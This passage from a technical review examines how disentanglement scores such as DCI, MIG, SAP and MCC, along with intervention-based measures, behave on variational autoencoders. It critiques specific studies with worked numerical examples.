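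They also report that scores based on mutual information fell after the harmless omission. By exact calculation, however, MIG should rise from 0.8 to 1, because removing the redundant dimension removes the false duplicate. The measured fall probably comes from estimating mutual information with a finite sample.

None of the tested scores showed that an omission was harmless when the missing factor depended on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to a probe that failed to learn the relation. A better probe would correct R², but D would still be below 1, because the probe would need two dimensions to predict the missing factor, and each of those dimensions would then be used to predict two factors. With ten factors, D would be 0.92 if the probe relied equally on the two dimensions to predict the missing factor.

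### Codes longer than the list of factors

Extra dimensions can make a mixed code look disentangled. Joshi and colleagues took five independent factors and made every code dimension a weighted sum of them. D was about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many dimensions as factors and about 0.80 with ten times as many, although each dimension was just as mixed.

The reason is similar to the one suggested earlier for raw pixels. A linear probe needs only five of these dimensions to recover a factor exactly, and a sparse probe such as lasso leaves the rest unused. In a code with fifty dimensions, the probes for different factors will often use different ones. If each of the five probes used five dimensions selected at random and weighted them equally, D would be about 0.25 for a code with eight dimensions and 0.84 for one with fifty. Real weights are uneven, which helps explain why the measured score for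 the short code was higher than 0.25.

A longer code is also more likely to have a dimension that closely matches a factor by chance. With eight random mixtures of five independent factors, the chance that at least one has a correlation above 0.9 with a given factor is about 11%. With fifty mixtures, it is about 52%. Trees can use such a match by testing the best-matched dimension first.

A high D for a long code may therefore mean only that the probes for different factors relied on different dimensions. That might be enough for someone who wants to read factors from the code, but it would mislead someone who wants to adjust a dimension without affecting other factors.

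The problem is milder when a code contains one clean copy of every factor and an equal number of dimensions that mix them. Joshi and colleagues class such codes as disentangled and report a D near 1 for twenty factors and forty dimensions. By DCI's definition this score is too high, because half the dimensions represent several factors. The probe barely uses those dimensions, so they get almost no weight in D.

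D handles groups of dimensions better, as the sine-and-cosine codes showed. It stayed near 1 for every group size tested, while MCC fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to about 0.65 with ten, because MCC matches each factor to a single dimension. Scores based on mutual information fell similarly. Duplicating dimensions left D, MCC and R² unchanged, but MIG is 0 once the dimension encoding each factor has an exact copy.

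### Random codes as a baseline

The D scores of random codes were most inflated when there were few dimensions per factor. R² stayed near 0 because Joshi and colleagues tested its probe on held-out data. MCC was the least reliable metric, and pure noise scored 0.83 on it when there were two samples per dimension and as many dimensions as factors.

Choosing the best match inflates MCC. In a sample of n images, the correlation between unrelated variables is typically about 1/√n, but the largest of L such correlations is roughly √(2 ln L / n). Joshi and colleagues use this larger value as an approximate lower limit for a random code's MCC.

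They conclude from their experiments that the inflation depends on L/n, the ratio of dimensions to samples, and they warn against MCC when it exceeds 0.1. Their formula doesn't quite support relying on the ratio alone. The limit is 0.48 for 10 dimensions and 20 samples, but only 0.05 at the same ratio with 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 samples. The formula isn't a reliable guide either, because the measured inflation was larger than it predicts. Scoring a matching random code avoids relying on either rule.

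### The checklist and its limits

Based on their results, Joshi and colleagues recommend several checks before scoring a code. These are comparing its length with the sample size, computing the random-code baseline, and establishing whether the factors are correlated and whether the code is longer or shorter than the list of factors. The sample also has to be large enough for the chosen score to stabilize.

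If the factors are independent and the code has one dimension per factor, they consider D, MCC and R² all reliable. For correlated factors they recommend R². That is good advice for someone who only needs to know whether the factors are recoverable, but R² doesn't measure disentanglement. The sum-and-difference code for two coin flips mixes both factors in each dimension and still has an R² of 1. To find out whether the dimensions separate correlated factors, it would be better to score D or MIG on samples in which the factors vary independently, if these are available.

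For codes with more dimensions than factors, the checklist recommends using several scores rather than relying on one, and comparing the results with those for a code of matching length. It also warns that a high D is not evidence of disentanglement in a long, linearly mixed code, and that scores which compare variables in pairs can't detect a factor that depends on several others jointly. The test suite has been released so that others can try new scores on the same cases.

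The researchers acknowledge that these tests have limits. The tests used only artificial codes, so the results don't show how often trained encoders produce the problematic arrangements. They also leave out discrete factors, such as shape in dSprites, and encoders that output a random sample, as a VAE's encoder does during training. They cover only linear relations between correlated factors.

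## The argument that the scores are black-box evaluations

DCI, MIG and SAP need only a list of codes and the matching factor values, which is why Joshi and colleagues could score codes that no network had produced. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) base a broader criticism on the same fact. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, they write that the three scores "treat the model as a black box", and argue that the scores measure input–output relations without revealing the internal mechanisms through which disentanglement arises or fails. Their own experiments therefore change values inside VAEs.

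They make the charge briefly, but one can rebuild it as an argument:

1. Each score depends only on the joint distribution of factors and codes (how often each combination of their values occurs), and on the probe if there is one.
2. Two networks can have the same joint distribution and still differ inside.
3. The scores therefore cannot distinguish those networks.

Here "black box" refers to the model under study, whereas *DCI-ES* uses the term for the probes that SAGE can handle. A transparent probe would therefore not answer the objection. Lasso weights, for example, show how to read a factor from the code, but not how the encoder computed the code.

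### What goes into each formula

Chen and colleagues compute MIG from a joint distribution for each pair of code dimension and factor:

q(c_i, z_j) = Σ_n p(z_j) p(x_n | z_j) q(c_i | x_n)

The joint distribution of a code c_i and a factor is a sum over the images x_n, and it depends on the encoder only through q(c_i | x_n), the distribution of codes that the encoder outputs for an image. The mutual information and the factor's entropy are both computed from this joint distribution, so two encoders with the same outputs have the same MIG, even if their earlier layers differ.

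The same is true of SAP. Its squared correlations, threshold accuracies and variance check all follow from the joint distribution of c_i and z_j.

DCI needs a little more care because it trains a probe, but the probe never uses anything from the model except its codes. With lasso and rescaled data, the weights w for a factor minimise

wᵀMw − 2wᵀr + α Σ_i |w_i|

where M holds the correlations between code dimensions, r holds each dimension's correlation with the factor, and α is the strength of the penalty. A random forest also receives only codes and factor values, plus some random choices, so the same data and random seed produce the same forest.

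A researcher could therefore save the codes and factor values, delete the network, and still compute all three scores. MIG and SAP use even less information than the argument assumes, as the XOR copy showed.

### Two encoders with identical codes

Suppose a dataset has 40 pictures, one for each combination of ten colours and four shapes (triangle, square, pentagon and hexagon). One encoder has a colour pathway, which outputs the average hue of the coloured pixels as c_1, and a shape pathway, which counts the corners of the outline and outputs the count as c_2. The other encoder is a 40-entry lookup table that finds the stored picture matching the input pixel for pixel and outputs the hue and corner count listed beside it.

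For any given picture, both encoders produce the same code, so their scores are equal even though the encoders have little in common internally. Assuming an ideal probe, D, C and MIG are all 1.

| Change | Two pathways | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of c_1 | Change one weight | Rewrite 40 entries |
| Disable one pathway or one entry | Lose one factor for all 40 pictures | Lose both factors for one picture |
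| Move a shape by one pixel | Same code as before | No matching entry |

The argument applies only to images on which the encoders' codes agree. If the test set included pictures of the moved shape, the encoders would output different codes and their scores could differ, so a more varied test set can expose some hidden differences. Standard datasets don't always allow this. For example, a model trained on all of dSprites has no unseen dSprites images left for a test.

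Trained networks can behave like the lookup table too. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a network that learns addition modulo a fixed number. It first fits individual pairs of numbers without a general rule, and later produces the same answers with a single algorithm. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) show in *Are UFOs Real?* how long this change can take. Their transformer, which learned division modulo 97, got at least 99% of its training problems right within 1,000 steps, and its training accuracy barely changed after that. Its accuracy on unseen problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000.

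Other differences appear only when someone changes a weight, so no test set could reveal them. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) builds |x| by hand as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Suppose one network multiplies this sum by a single weight k, while another multiplies the two terms by separate weights a and b. If all three weights are 1, the networks give the same output for every x. Halving k halves the slope on both sides of zero, but halving a halves it only for x > 0.

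*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) argues similarly that two causal models can predict the same result for every intervention on the observed variables and still contain different mechanisms. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but its point also applies to the older beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores. Computing those scores involves intervening on the picture, and both |x| networks would pass any such test equally well.

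### The decoder never enters

The formulas for DCI, MIG and SAP don't include the decoder, so replacing a VAE's decoder with one that draws a blank square for every code would not change the scores. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan nevertheless present SAP as agreeing better than earlier scores with the disentanglement visible in the decoder's output. Any such agreement must come from training, which fits the decoder to the codes.

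Training does not fully determine the decoder, though. Suppose c_1 and c_2 are both copies of z_1. A decoder could use c_1 alone, c_2 alone or their average, and it would reconstruct every image perfectly in each case because the copies always match. But raising c_1 by one unit while keeping c_2 fixed would raise z_1 in the image by 1, 0 or 0.5, respectively. The three models have the same scores and reconstruction error, but they respond differently to the same edit.

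The scores do constrain the decoder in one case, when each factor has its own code dimension, every combination of factors occurs in the data, and the decoder rebuilds every image exactly. Replacing the colour entry in a red square's code with the entry for blue then gives the code of a blue square, which the decoder draws correctly. So in such a model, high scores and perfect reconstructions together guarantee that each dimension controls a single factor, at least over the values it takes in the data. Trained models are usually far from this ideal, as their MIG scores on dSprites showed.

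A measure that involves the decoder avoids the problem. Roy and colleagues propose one that changes a code dimension and records how much the decoded image changes. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines a decoder as disentangled if changing one part of the learned code changes the image exactly as changing the corresponding true factor would.

In one version of their theory, two factors are independent if they affect separate sets of pixels. This definition doesn't depend on how often the factors' values occur together, whereas MIG does. They prove when a learned model must recover the true factors, but they don't provide a ready-made score for a trained VAE.

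### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks with nearly identical outputs and very different internals. Each network draws a single picture by mapping each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre to a colour, so the picture shows the network's response to every input.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next batch, while mutations changed the networks and gradually made them larger. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. The researchers rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the picture, and the copy looks identical to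 the original.

Because the inputs are positions, one can also draw each hidden neuron's responses as a picture. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing selected single weights in the bred network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, while single-weight changes in the copy distorted the whole picture.

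Kumar, Clune and colleagues call the copy's internal organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be one regularity, such as the two halves of a face. It is entangled because functions that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. They hypothesise that conventional gradient descent towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured, entangled networks, even when the networks perform well.

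Pictures of single neurons would miss any orderly features that the copy contains as mixtures of neurons. The researchers therefore also examined the principal components of each layer and changed the weights in random directions, and they still found disorder. However, they judged the order by eye and studied only three pictures in depth: the skull, a butterfly and an apple.

The evidence about language models is less direct. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests it used different procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 gets both right, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues point out that it might have either a single procedure or separate ones that cover more cases.

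The experiment with the two skull networks supports the claim that networks with matching outputs can differ internally, but it doesn't test DCI, MIG or SAP directly, because none of these scores was computed for the networks. If we treated the output colours as a code and the pixel coordinates as factors, the two networks would have to score nearly the same, because their pictures are nearly the same. Scores computed on a hidden layer would probably differ.

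The internal differences have practical effects. Lehman and Stanley retrained networks on part of a picture, such as the area around the skull's mouth, first towards an altered version and then back to the original. After 30 cycles, the bred networks had damaged the rest of the picture less than the trained copies had. This advantage disappeared when the alteration was an X painted on one side of the skull, a change that doesn't fit the network's internal organisation.

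In a further test, they added spare neurons to the bred networks, with connections so weak that the pictures initially stayed the same. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot during retraining. This effect could not be predicted from the starting pictures.

Gradient descent doesn't have to produce such disorder. Sheppard and colleagues added a training penalty that favours regular hidden activations. Networks trained with and without the penalty drew almost the same butterfly, but the hidden neurons of the penalised network followed the butterfly's structure more closely. In the modular division task, the penalty let a transformer reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps.

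### Are codes inputs, outputs or internals?

DCI, MIG and SAP are more exactly described as correlational at one layer than as "input–output" measures. A VAE's input is an image and its output is a reconstruction, but the scores never use the reconstruction. They use the code, a layer of activations in the middle of the model. One could also compute them at every other layer to find where the factors become separate.

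That layer can still reveal something about how the model works. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on the concept of representation, treats finding useful information in a usable format as a major step towards understanding a system, but one that provides only "how possibly" answers. A high MIG shows that later layers could read colour from one dimension, but it doesn't show whether they do.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction in research on whether networks store concepts as directions in their activations. It separates the claim that a layer contains a representation from the claim that later computation uses it. Probing alone can't establish the second claim, which requires replacing the representation and checking that the output changes accordingly.

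The scores can, however, support a causal conclusion in one direction, from the factors to the code. When an experimenter sets the factors independently, as in dSprites, a dependence between colour and c_1 can't come from another factor that varies with colour, so changing the colour must change the distribution of c_1. The data then work like a randomised experiment on the encoder, though they don't show which layers carry the effect or what happens after the code. If the factors are correlated, this conclusion fails, because c_1 may respond only to something else that varies with colour.

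### Comparison as the original purpose

The scores do not depend on how a network computes its code, which is an advantage when comparing learning methods. Eastwood and Williams wanted to "compare models on an equal basis", and they scored PCA, a single linear projection, beside deep VAEs and InfoGAN. PCA has no separate pathways, so a score that counted them would not have suited this comparison. Chen and colleagues likewise introduce MIG by saying that disentangling algorithms are hard to compare without a proper metric. Neither paper offers its score as an explanation of how a network works.

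The scores can help to identify what in the training method causes disentanglement. Chen and colleagues removed the part of the VAE penalty that limits how much information the code carries about the image, and performance did not change significantly. Raising the weight on the penalty for dependence between code dimensions did improve MIG, which points to a cause of disentanglement. The charge by Roy and colleagues is therefore too broad if it means that the scores can't help to explain how disentanglement arises, but it is correct about the mechanism inside the trained network.

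The original papers sometimes promise more than comparison. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan list intervention among the benefits of disentangled representations, since a user could change some code dimensions and observe the effects, but their SAP score doesn't test for this.

### When the difference matters

The lookup table is as good as the encoder with two pathways for someone who only wants to read colour and shape from the codes of familiar pictures. It is also as good for someone who wants to remove a person's sex from a code before passing it on, because the recipient sees only the code. The removal succeeds if no probe can recover the attribute from the code, however the encoder produced it.

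By contrast, the result of editing a code dimension to alter a picture depends on the decoder, so the test has to include it. The result of editing the weights depends on how the computation is divided among the network's parts, as with the single weight k and the separate weights a and b.

New conditions also expose differences that the scores can miss. If the new conditions are new images, one can collect some, label their factors and recompute the scores, which would reveal the lookup table's failure on shifted shapes. If the network will be trained further, new images aren't enough, because the bred skull and its copy agree on every pixel until training resumes. One has to retrain both and compare what they forget.

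Explaining how a network separates colour from shape requires changing something inside it. Disabling the colour pathway in the first encoder would remove colour from all 40 codes and leave shape intact. Changing a single entry in the lookup table would not have that effect.

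## Interventions inside variational autoencoders

Researchers have intervened on trained VAEs by changing the encoder's input image, the latent code or, in a few cases, the activations in between. How much an experiment reveals about the model's internals depends on which of these it changes and where it measures the effect.

### Changing factors and watching the code

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, introduced the Interventional Robustness Score (IRS). It measures how far a code dimension moves when one factor stays fixed and the others change. For code dimension c_i and factor z_j,

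IRS_ij = 1 − (largest shift in c_i with z_j fixed) / (largest shift in c_i with nothing fixed)

Both shifts are distances from the average code, and the one in the numerator is averaged over the values of z_j. A dimension's score is its highest IRS across all factors.

Suppose c_1 = z_1 + 0.5z_2, where each factor is −1 or 1 with equal probability. With z_1 fixed at 1, c_1 has an average of 1 and is 0.5 away from it for either value of z_2. With nothing fixed, c_1 can be up to 1.5 away from its average of 0. The score is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or about 0.67.

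Because IRS uses the largest shift, it can reveal rare or accumulated disturbances that DCI and mutual information average away. In a DIP-VAE trained on dSprites, one dimension followed scale closely. Among all dimensions tested, it ranked in the top 18% by DCI-style importance and the top third by mutual information, but in the bottom 4% by robustness, because changing the position or orientation could also change its value a lot.

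Suter and colleagues estimate IRS from labelled images and the encoder's outputs, without using the model's internals or the decoder. The two encoders with identical codes from the earlier example would therefore have the same IRS. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024), which uses IRS as a yardstick for other scores, states that if this robustness holds, changing a code dimension will change only the matching factor in a generated image. That also requires the decoder to use the dimension in the same way as the encoder does, which IRS doesn't check.

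### Four levels of intervention

Roy (2025), in *Causal Intervention Framework for Variational Auto Encoder Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried a wider range of interventions on three kinds of VAE. The 2026 revision, by Roy, Misra and colleagues, is much larger and is the paper that makes the black-box charge. Its framework has four levels:

| Level | What the researcher changes | What the researcher records |
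|---|---|---|
| Input | One factor in the picture | Changes in the code and other layers |
| Code | One code dimension | Changes in the decoded picture |
| Activation patching | One unit inside the network | Changes in the decoded picture |
| Mediation | One factor, with part of the network controlled | How much of the effect passes through that part |

Activation patching comes from research on language models. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes it as running the network three times, first on a clean input, then on an altered input, and then on the clean input again with a chosen activation copied from the altered run. Any difference between the first and third outputs must come from that activation. In a VAE, one could copy a single encoder channel from a run on a picture of a heart into a run on a picture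 of a square, then see whether the reconstruction becomes more heart-shaped.

In mediation analysis, the researcher changes a factor, such as shape, and measures the total effect on the code. They then copy only one component's activations from the changed run into the original run, keeping the rest as they were. The resulting change in the code is the part of the total effect that passes through that component.

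### Effect strength, specificity and circuit modularity

Roy and colleagues summarise the interventions with three new measures. Causal effect strength (CES) is the size of the change in the picture when one code dimension changes:

CES_i = average of ‖g(c) − g(c with c_i set to v)‖

Here g is the decoder, v runs from −3 to 3, and the bars denote the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. A model's CES is the average over its dimensions.

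Specificity measures how concentrated that change is within the picture:

S_i = 1 / (H_i + ε)

where H_i is the entropy of the squared change across pixels and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For a picture with four pixels, suppose changing c_1 raises one pixel by 1, while changing c_2 raises all four by 0.5. Both changes have a size of 1. The first has an entropy of 0 and a huge specificity, while the second has an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms) and a specificity of 0.72.

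Neither measure uses the factors. A dimension that changes only the wall colour in 3DShapes has low specificity because the wall covers many pixels. One that changes the shape and colour of a small object together has higher specificity, even though it mixes two factors.

Circuit modularity does use the factors. For each factor z_j, one changes it in the picture and lists the resulting changes Δ_j across the units of a layer. Then

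M = 1 − average of |ρ(Δ_j, Δ_k)|

where ρ is the correlation between the lists for two factors and the average covers all pairs. It is 1 if every pair of lists is uncorrelated. This differs from modularity in the DCI sense, which requires each code dimension to represent a single factor.

### Ninety training runs

The revised study trained six kinds of model on five datasets with three random seeds each, for a total of 90 runs. The models were an ordinary VAE, beta-VAE with β = 4, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-II and VQ-VAE. VQ-VAE replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook, so its codes are discrete. The datasets were dSprites, 3DShapes, MPI3D, CelebA and SmallNORB, which has photographs of toys. Every model had ten code dimensions and trained for 30 passes through the data.

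The main finding is that, among the five continuous models, those with higher CES tended to have lower DCI disentanglement (D). The correlation was −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3DShapes, but it was not statistically significant on CelebA or SmallNORB. In several MPI3D runs, dead dimensions made DCI infinite.

The table gives averages on 3DShapes, with circuit modularity measured at the code layer.

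| Model | D | MIG | SAP | FactorVAE score | Circuit modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| FactorVAE | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

DIP-VAE-II ranks first on D, but beta-VAE has nearly twice its MIG. We would expect this if DIP-VAE-II spread each factor over several dimensions without mixing factors within a dimension. Roy and colleagues say that beta-VAE also leads on SAP, but DIP-VAE-II is slightly ahead in their table, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

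They also call the older beta-VAE score nearly useless because it was between 0.22 and 0.24 for every model. But Kumar and colleagues found that the score was above 80% for ordinary VAEs on dSprites, so the low values seem more likely to come from an error in the calculation than from a fault in the score.

### How secure is the trade-off?

Each correlation uses one average per model, so it has at most five data points. On dSprites, leaving out beta-VAE changes the correlation from −0.95 to −0.42. Beta-VAE's D ranged from 0.16 to 0.47 across its three seeds, so its average is uncertain.

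The published correlation of −0.98 for 3DShapes matches the averages only if one leaves out DIP-VAE-II, the model with the highest D. With all five models, the correlation is about −0.92, which is still strong.

The study also tests fewer distinct methods than it names. Beta-TCVAE differs from an ordinary VAE only in how it weights the three parts of the penalty, and this study set all three weights to 1. The beta-TCVAE runs are therefore repeats of the ordinary VAE, and the differences between the two show how much results vary without any change of method.

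On CelebA, the ordinary VAE had a D of 0.099 and its repeat had 0.081. Roy and colleagues conclude that adding any disentanglement penalty worsened performance on CelebA. But D fell by 0.018 between the ordinary VAE and its repeat, with no added penalty, so a drop of that size in another model would be weak evidence against its method.

A separate experiment gives better evidence of a trade-off, at least within beta-VAE. It varied only β, on dSprites with one seed.

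| β | D | CES |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 0.57 | 3.1 |

CES falls at every step, and the correlation between D and CES is −0.94. The paper attributes the dip in D at β = 8 to a conflict over the model's capacity. A simpler explanation is that this seed gave the highest D of the three at β = 4. In the same experiment on FactorVAE, an eightfold increase in the penalty changed neither score noticeably, so it shows no trade-off.

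The first version of the study suggested the opposite. Its three models had disentanglement scores of 0.064, 0.051 and 0.084, and CES values of 3.99, 3.43 and 4.59, which gives a correlation of 0.99. That version attributed good disentanglement to strong causal effects combined with circuit modularity. It reported a correlation of 0.94 between disentanglement and the product of the two, but the averages in its table give a correlation of −0.03.

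The revised paper nevertheless concludes that the trade-off appeared in all five datasets. Its results support this for only two of them, and the correlation in one of those two depends heavily on a single model.

### What a fall in effect strength means

Roy and colleagues interpret the trade-off to mean that disentanglement makes each dimension less expressive. But part of the fall in CES may come from averaging over all ten dimensions. A perfect one-to-one code for dSprites would use five dimensions and leave five unused, so its average CES would be half that of the active dimensions, even if those were as strong as before. In one beta-VAE, the strongest dimension had a CES of 8.4 and the weakest 1.1, compared with 10.5 and 4.6 in an ordinary VAE, so the weakest fell proportionally much more than the strongest.

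Blurry reconstructions can also lower CES. Moving a sharp white square switches pixels between black and white, while moving a grey smear changes each pixel less. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) measured this relation in a follow-up, *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, on four tabular datasets and dSprites. Across 75 models, CES had a correlation of −0.89 with reconstruction error. They believe a strong penalty weakens the dimensions by worsening reconstruction, but note that some differences in CES remain when errors are similar. Even so, a low CES doesn't show that a model has traded strength for disentanglement.

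The follow-up also changes how far CES moves each dimension. The original sweep from −3 to 3 can take a narrow dimension far beyond its normal values, into a range where the decoder has had no training. The new version scales the sweep to each dimension's usual spread, measured as the larger of the variation of its means across images and the encoder's noise. Roy and colleagues give the example of a dimension with a spread of 0.1, whose effect the old sweep would overstate tenfold.

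That example is extreme for a well-regularised VAE. The usual penalty pushes each dimension's total variance, which is the variance of the means plus that of the noise, towards 1. If the total is 1, at least one of the two variances is 0.5 or more, so the larger standard deviation is at least about 0.7 and the overstatement is at most about 1.4 times. The correction matters more for models that miss this target.

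With the new CES, the dSprites results no longer show the original trade-off. The follow-up used a genuine beta-TCVAE and a DCI-style score based on how codes respond to groups of pixels. Across its five model averages, CES has a correlation of −0.04 with that score and −0.78 with MIG, but neither is statistically significant with five points. This isn't an exact replication, because the models and the disentanglement score both differ from those in the original study, but it doesn't support a general trade-off between CES and D.

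### Discrete codes and inactive dimensions

CES can also miss a latent dimension's effect in a VQ-VAE, because the sweep may never switch the dimension from one codebook entry to another. If a codebook contains only the entries 0 and 10, a sweep from −3 to 3 maps every value to 0 and the image doesn't change, even though the decoder might respond strongly to a switch between entries. On dSprites, the average CES for VQ-VAE was 0.17, and only one dimension was above 1.

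Roy and colleagues say that VQ-VAE had near-zero CES on every dataset, but its average CES was 9.4 on 3DShapes. On SmallNORB it was 1.8, over half the ordinary VAE's 3.4. How much the quantiser masks the effect of an intervention therefore depends on the codebook. Roy and colleagues suggest swapping codebook entries directly, which would avoid this masking.

Specificity fails in the opposite direction, giving the highest possible value to a dimension that does nothing. If nothing in the picture changes, H_i is 0 and the formula gives 1/ε. VQ-VAE's average specificity on dSprites was above 200,000, compared with about 0.19 for the continuous models.

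The study also uses CES, with a threshold of 1, to count active dimensions. Beta-VAE had eight active dimensions on MPI3D and seven on SmallNORB, which Roy and colleagues present as evidence that its penalty shuts down capacity the model needs. They call it the only continuous model to lose dimensions, although their table also shows one inactive dimension each for the ordinary VAE and FactorVAE on SmallNORB. Using the same threshold across datasets is hard to defend because CES depends on image size and contrast. An ordinary VAE's average CES is about 23 on 3DShapes and 3.4 on SmallNORB, so a dimension can fall below the threshold much more easily on SmallNORB.

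### High circuit modularity in a mixed code

On CelebA, DIP-VAE-II (0.68) and beta-VAE (0.35) had higher circuit modularity than the ordinary VAE (0.24), but lower D. Roy and colleagues suggest that these models have separate circuits that each encode a mixture of correlated attributes. The beta-VAE difference of 0.11 may only be variation between runs, since the ordinary VAE and its beta-TCVAE repeat (0.17) differed by 0.07. The DIP-VAE-II difference of 0.44 is too large to explain this way.

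The formula offers another explanation, which doesn't need correlated attributes. Take three independent factors and this code:

c_1 = z_1 + z_2 + z_3
c_2 = z_1 − z_2 − z_3
c_3 = −z_1 + z_2 − z_3
c_4 = −z_1 − z_2 + z_3

Increasing z_1 by one changes the four dimensions by (1, 1, −1, −1). Increasing z_2 by one changes them by (1, −1, 1, −1), and increasing z_3 by one changes them by (1, −1, −1, 1). Each pair of lists has a correlation of 0, so circuit modularity is 1. But every dimension mixes all three factors equally, and D computed from mutual information is 0.

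A clean code, in which each factor has its own dimension, can score lower. If there are L dimensions in all, each list has a single non-zero entry, and the correlation between any two lists is −1/(L − 1). Circuit modularity is then 0 for two dimensions, 0.67 for four and 0.89 for ten. A code can therefore have high circuit modularity and a low D without any hidden structure that D fails to measure, because the two formulas give high scores to different patterns in the same code.

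The first version also had a score for whether a unit responds to one factor or several. The formula gives a score equal to the number of factors when a unit responds to only one, and a score of 1 when it responds equally to all of them, which is the reverse of what the text describes. The formula can't give a value below 1, yet the reported averages for the code layer were 0.49 to 0.84. In the revised study, every model on every dataset scored about 1, which Roy and colleagues interpret as 100% single-factor units. They attribute the change from 27–59% in the first version to a different way of measuring responses. Neither set of percentages is good evidence about what the units do.

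### Looking between the picture and the code

CES and specificity depend only on the decoder's input codes and output images, so two decoders that produce the same images from the same codes would have the same values even if their internal layers differed. The black-box objection therefore applies to CES too, but at the decoder. Both measures would still expose a decoder that ignores one of two identical code dimensions, which DCI, MIG and SAP cannot do.

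Circuit modularity can describe any layer, but the study's comparison uses values for the code layer. In the study's first version, the first two encoder layers scored exactly 1.000 in all three models, while in the revision the encoder's convolutional layers scored near 0 on 3DShapes. The datasets differ, but such a large reversal makes it hard to draw conclusions from either set of values.

In this framework, patching and mediation intervene between picture and code. Patching has no summary score, so it contributes nothing to the model comparisons. In an experiment that removed one level at a time, removing code interventions eliminated CES and specificity, removing input interventions eliminated circuit modularity, and removing patching left all four summary measures intact. Each loss follows from the definition of the measure, although Roy and colleagues present the results as evidence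 that the levels provide distinct information.

The mediation results are difficult to interpret. For shape in a beta-VAE on dSprites, the revised study reports strengths of 0.139, 0.120 and 0.001 in the three convolutional layers, and concludes that the last layer only refines information encoded by the earlier two. The first version had reported 0.357, 0.501 and 0.613 for beta-VAE, with the last layer strongest. If the layers form a simple chain, everything that reaches the code must pass through the last one, so a value near 0 can't mean that the layer is unimportant.

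The follow-up had this problem because it used encoders in which each layer receives input only from the one before. Holding any whole layer at its original values blocks the entire effect of a changed input, so the mediated share was close to 1 for every layer and every group of features. Patching whole layers was equally uninformative, because replacing any layer's values with those from a second picture makes all later layers compute that picture's code.

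To find out what each layer in a chain contributes, one has to replace part of a layer. The result depends on which part is replaced, which images are used, and how the change is measured. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) gives the same warning about patching in language models.

### Interventions that test for selective control

Other researchers had intervened on VAEs before this framework, with results that are easier to relate to disentanglement. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) change one code dimension, decode the result, and encode the new image. If the decoder ignores that dimension, the change does not appear in the new code. If another dimension changes as well, the two are linked through the decoder.

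When the factors are known, one can choose changes that correspond to a single factor and record how strongly each code dimension responds. The Causal Disentanglement Score (CDS) adds up each dimension's largest response to any factor, divides by the total of all responses, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

In a beta-VAE trained on 3DShapes, the DCI matrix linked dimension 4 to object size, but the interventions showed that dimension 20 was mainly responsible for size. Changing dimension 20 also changed dimension 4, but not vice versa. Although the correlation DCI found was real, someone using its matrix to resize the object could have picked the wrong dimension. This is the clearest case here of an intervention correcting one of the three scores, but it concerns a single model.

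CDS and D mostly agreed in their scores for whole models, with a correlation of 0.97 across the eight that Leeb and colleagues tested. These models had β from 1 to 8 and either 12 or 24 code dimensions. Both scores rose with β, as did MIG and IRS apart from small fluctuations. Unlike CES, CDS measures how selective an effect is, so it does not necessarily fall when disentanglement improves.

D was lower than CDS for every model. Leeb and colleagues attribute this to misleading correlations between code dimensions and factors, but the formulas could produce such a gap even without those correlations. If every dimension divides its importance 80% to 20% between two factors, CDS is 0.6 and D is 0.28, even when both are computed from the same matrix.

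Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, intervened on the channels inside the decoder of a beta-VAE trained to generate CelebA faces. They copied each channel's activations from one generated face into another, mapped which pixels changed, and grouped channels with similar maps. The three resulting groups mainly affected the background, the face and the hair. Copying the face group's activations from one image into another transferred the facial features and kept the second image's hair.

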